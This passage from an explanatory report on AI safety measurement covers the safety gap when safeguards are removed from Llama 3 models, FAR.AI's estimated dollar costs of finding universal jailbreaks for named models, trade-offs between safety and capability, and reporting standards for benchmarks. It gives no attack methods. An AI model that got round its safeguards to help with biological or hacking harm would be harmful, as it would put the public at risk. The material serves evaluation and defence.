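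In the Llama 3 family, accuracy in biology ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with under 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Using these round figures for a small and a large model gives

| Model | Accuracy | *E* with safeguards | *E* without safeguards | Safety gap |
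|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| Large | 85% | 0.043 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widens as models get larger. In this example, the safeguards block the same share of help in both models, so the wider gap comes entirely from the larger model's greater knowledge. The comparison shows how much more help a model would give if its safeguards were removed, which developers need to know before publishing its weights. It doesn't show that larger models have worse safeguards.

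The product of WMDP accuracy and the compliance rate would equal the share of dangerous requests that get a correct answer if accuracy and compliance were independent and the model were as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless WMDP questions. Suppose a model can correctly answer half of the dangerous requests and complies with half. The product is 0.25, but the true share could be anywhere from zero, if the model complies only with requests it can't answer correctly, to 0.5.

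Guessing also affects the product, since a model that guesses on every question gets about 0.25. Correcting for chance turns accuracies of 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%, which makes the large model's safety gap twice the small one's instead of about one and a half times.

Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy and warn that it may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The measure also leaves out the quality of longer answers, which some methods of removing safeguards lowered by 10 to 30 points.

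### The price of an attack

Safeguards that are easy to defeat and safeguards that take months to defeat can produce the same safety gap. Measuring the attacker's costs distinguishes them. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that measures these costs in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for each. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

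Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every area tested and $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Money has a true zero and equal steps, so it makes sense to say that jailbreaking the two most resistant models would cost at least 240 times as much as jailbreaking Grok.

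The estimates are for an unskilled attacker, and FAR.AI says that an expert could find many more ways in. The $14,000 figure is also only a lower limit, so it doesn't show that the novices considered in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who have less than $30,000 to spend, would fail. Time could be measured instead of money. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models with the strongest safeguards as taking longer to defeat.

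If jailbreaking a model costs $58 and its help lets a criminal steal $10,000, the criminal's profit is the difference between the two figures. The cost of the jailbreak alone does not measure the damage, because two models may both cost $58 to jailbreak when one gives useless advice and the other gives expert help.

Yu and colleagues estimate the damage in dollars. They combine a benchmark's failure rate with how often people make the kind of request it tests and how much a typical incident costs. Their rough estimate for a medium-sized platform is tens of thousands of dollars a year. They also find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use. These figures depend on assumptions about incidents that nobody can measure well, and an estimate of a typical year's losses may leave out a rare catastrophe.

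### What a safety measure costs

Making a model safer can make it less useful. Researchers can measure this by running the same safety and capability tests before and after a change. If they apply the change at several strengths, the results form a trade-off curve, as in this invented example.

| Strength of safety training | Harmful requests refused | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80 |
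| Light | 85% | 79 |
| Medium | 93% | 77 |
| Strong | 96% | 69 |

The last step lowers the capability score by 8 points and raises the refusal rate by 3 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra refusals would prevent. But if another method reaches 93% refusal with a capability score of 79, it is better than medium training whatever units the scores use, because it has the same refusal rate and a higher capability score.

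A real comparison of this kind appears in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which tests ways of steering a model's internal activity to restore refusals. On Llama 3 8B, one method had a safety score of 0.80 to 0.82 but almost completely spoiled the model's replies to harmless prompts. Another reached the same safety range while disturbing those replies 3.5 to 7 times less. (The researchers inferred from the smaller disturbance that the harmless replies stayed usable, and didn't check this directly.)

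A trade-off curve needs a safety score and a capability score at every point. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) reports that safety training lowered a model's combined capability score only from 33.9 to 33.6 when the training also included ordinary tasks. Without those tasks, the score fell to 27.3. The paper gives no safety score for the model trained without them, so readers can't tell whether the larger loss came with any extra safety. The combined score also hides a trade-off between capabilities, since one of its tests rose by a point while another fell by three.

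Small capability losses are hard to detect. After the training in *ReSI*, three of the four models had no loss on GPQA-Diamond and changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The fourth, Ministral, lost more. All four scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower on instruction following. These results come from single runs, and GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* puts the typical standard error of a GPQA-Diamond score at about 3 points, so a small loss could easily go undetected. A trade-off curve also doesn't show any harm to abilities that the researchers didn't test.

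### What a chart or report should state

Whichever comparison a publisher chooses, readers need some basic facts to check it. The entries on the right are examples for an imaginary chart.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Items and attack effort | 298 HarmBench requests without the copyright items, 10 attempts at each |
| Judge | The model's exact version, the full rubric, the pass mark and agreement with human reviewers |
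| Chance level | 25% on the four-choice capability test; 100% on the safety test for refusing everything |
| Ceiling | Best score 97%; 6 of the 20 models above 95% |
| Model sample | The names, versions and test dates of all 20 models |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for every score, and the number of runs |
| Capabilities correlation | 0.35 with MMLU across the 20 models, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.69 |

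New guidance, NAAIMES, recommends several of these. Evaluators should check whether a benchmark is saturated or has the wrong range of difficulty, whether it has enough items, and whether automated grading agrees with human judgment on a representative sample. It also recommends baselines, such as human performance, for judging whether a score of 10% is good or bad. But the guidance mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out safeguard testing (including automated refusal tests), tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. A publisher who follows it for a chart's capability axis could therefore get little help with the safety axis or with interpreting the two together.

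NIST, the US standards agency, has released draft voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. The agency took comments until 31 March 2026. In a separate report on statistical methods, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a more detailed statistical model can often measure uncertainty more precisely. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes disclosure principles for all kinds of evaluators, from developers to government agencies.

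For safety tests, Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact prompts, rubrics and judge versions, because even small prompt changes can alter the verdicts. They found that 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but usually just a disclaimer. The last row of the table follows Ren and colleagues' recommendation.

Current practice is far from these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of a reply. Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outside testers gave 17% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none.

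98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, so readers can rarely check one tester against another. Reuel and colleagues could compare the same metric across organizations in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be sampling error, which the threshold doesn't account for. But if two testers can get such different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, a gap of a few points between scores from different publishers may reflect only how each ran the test.
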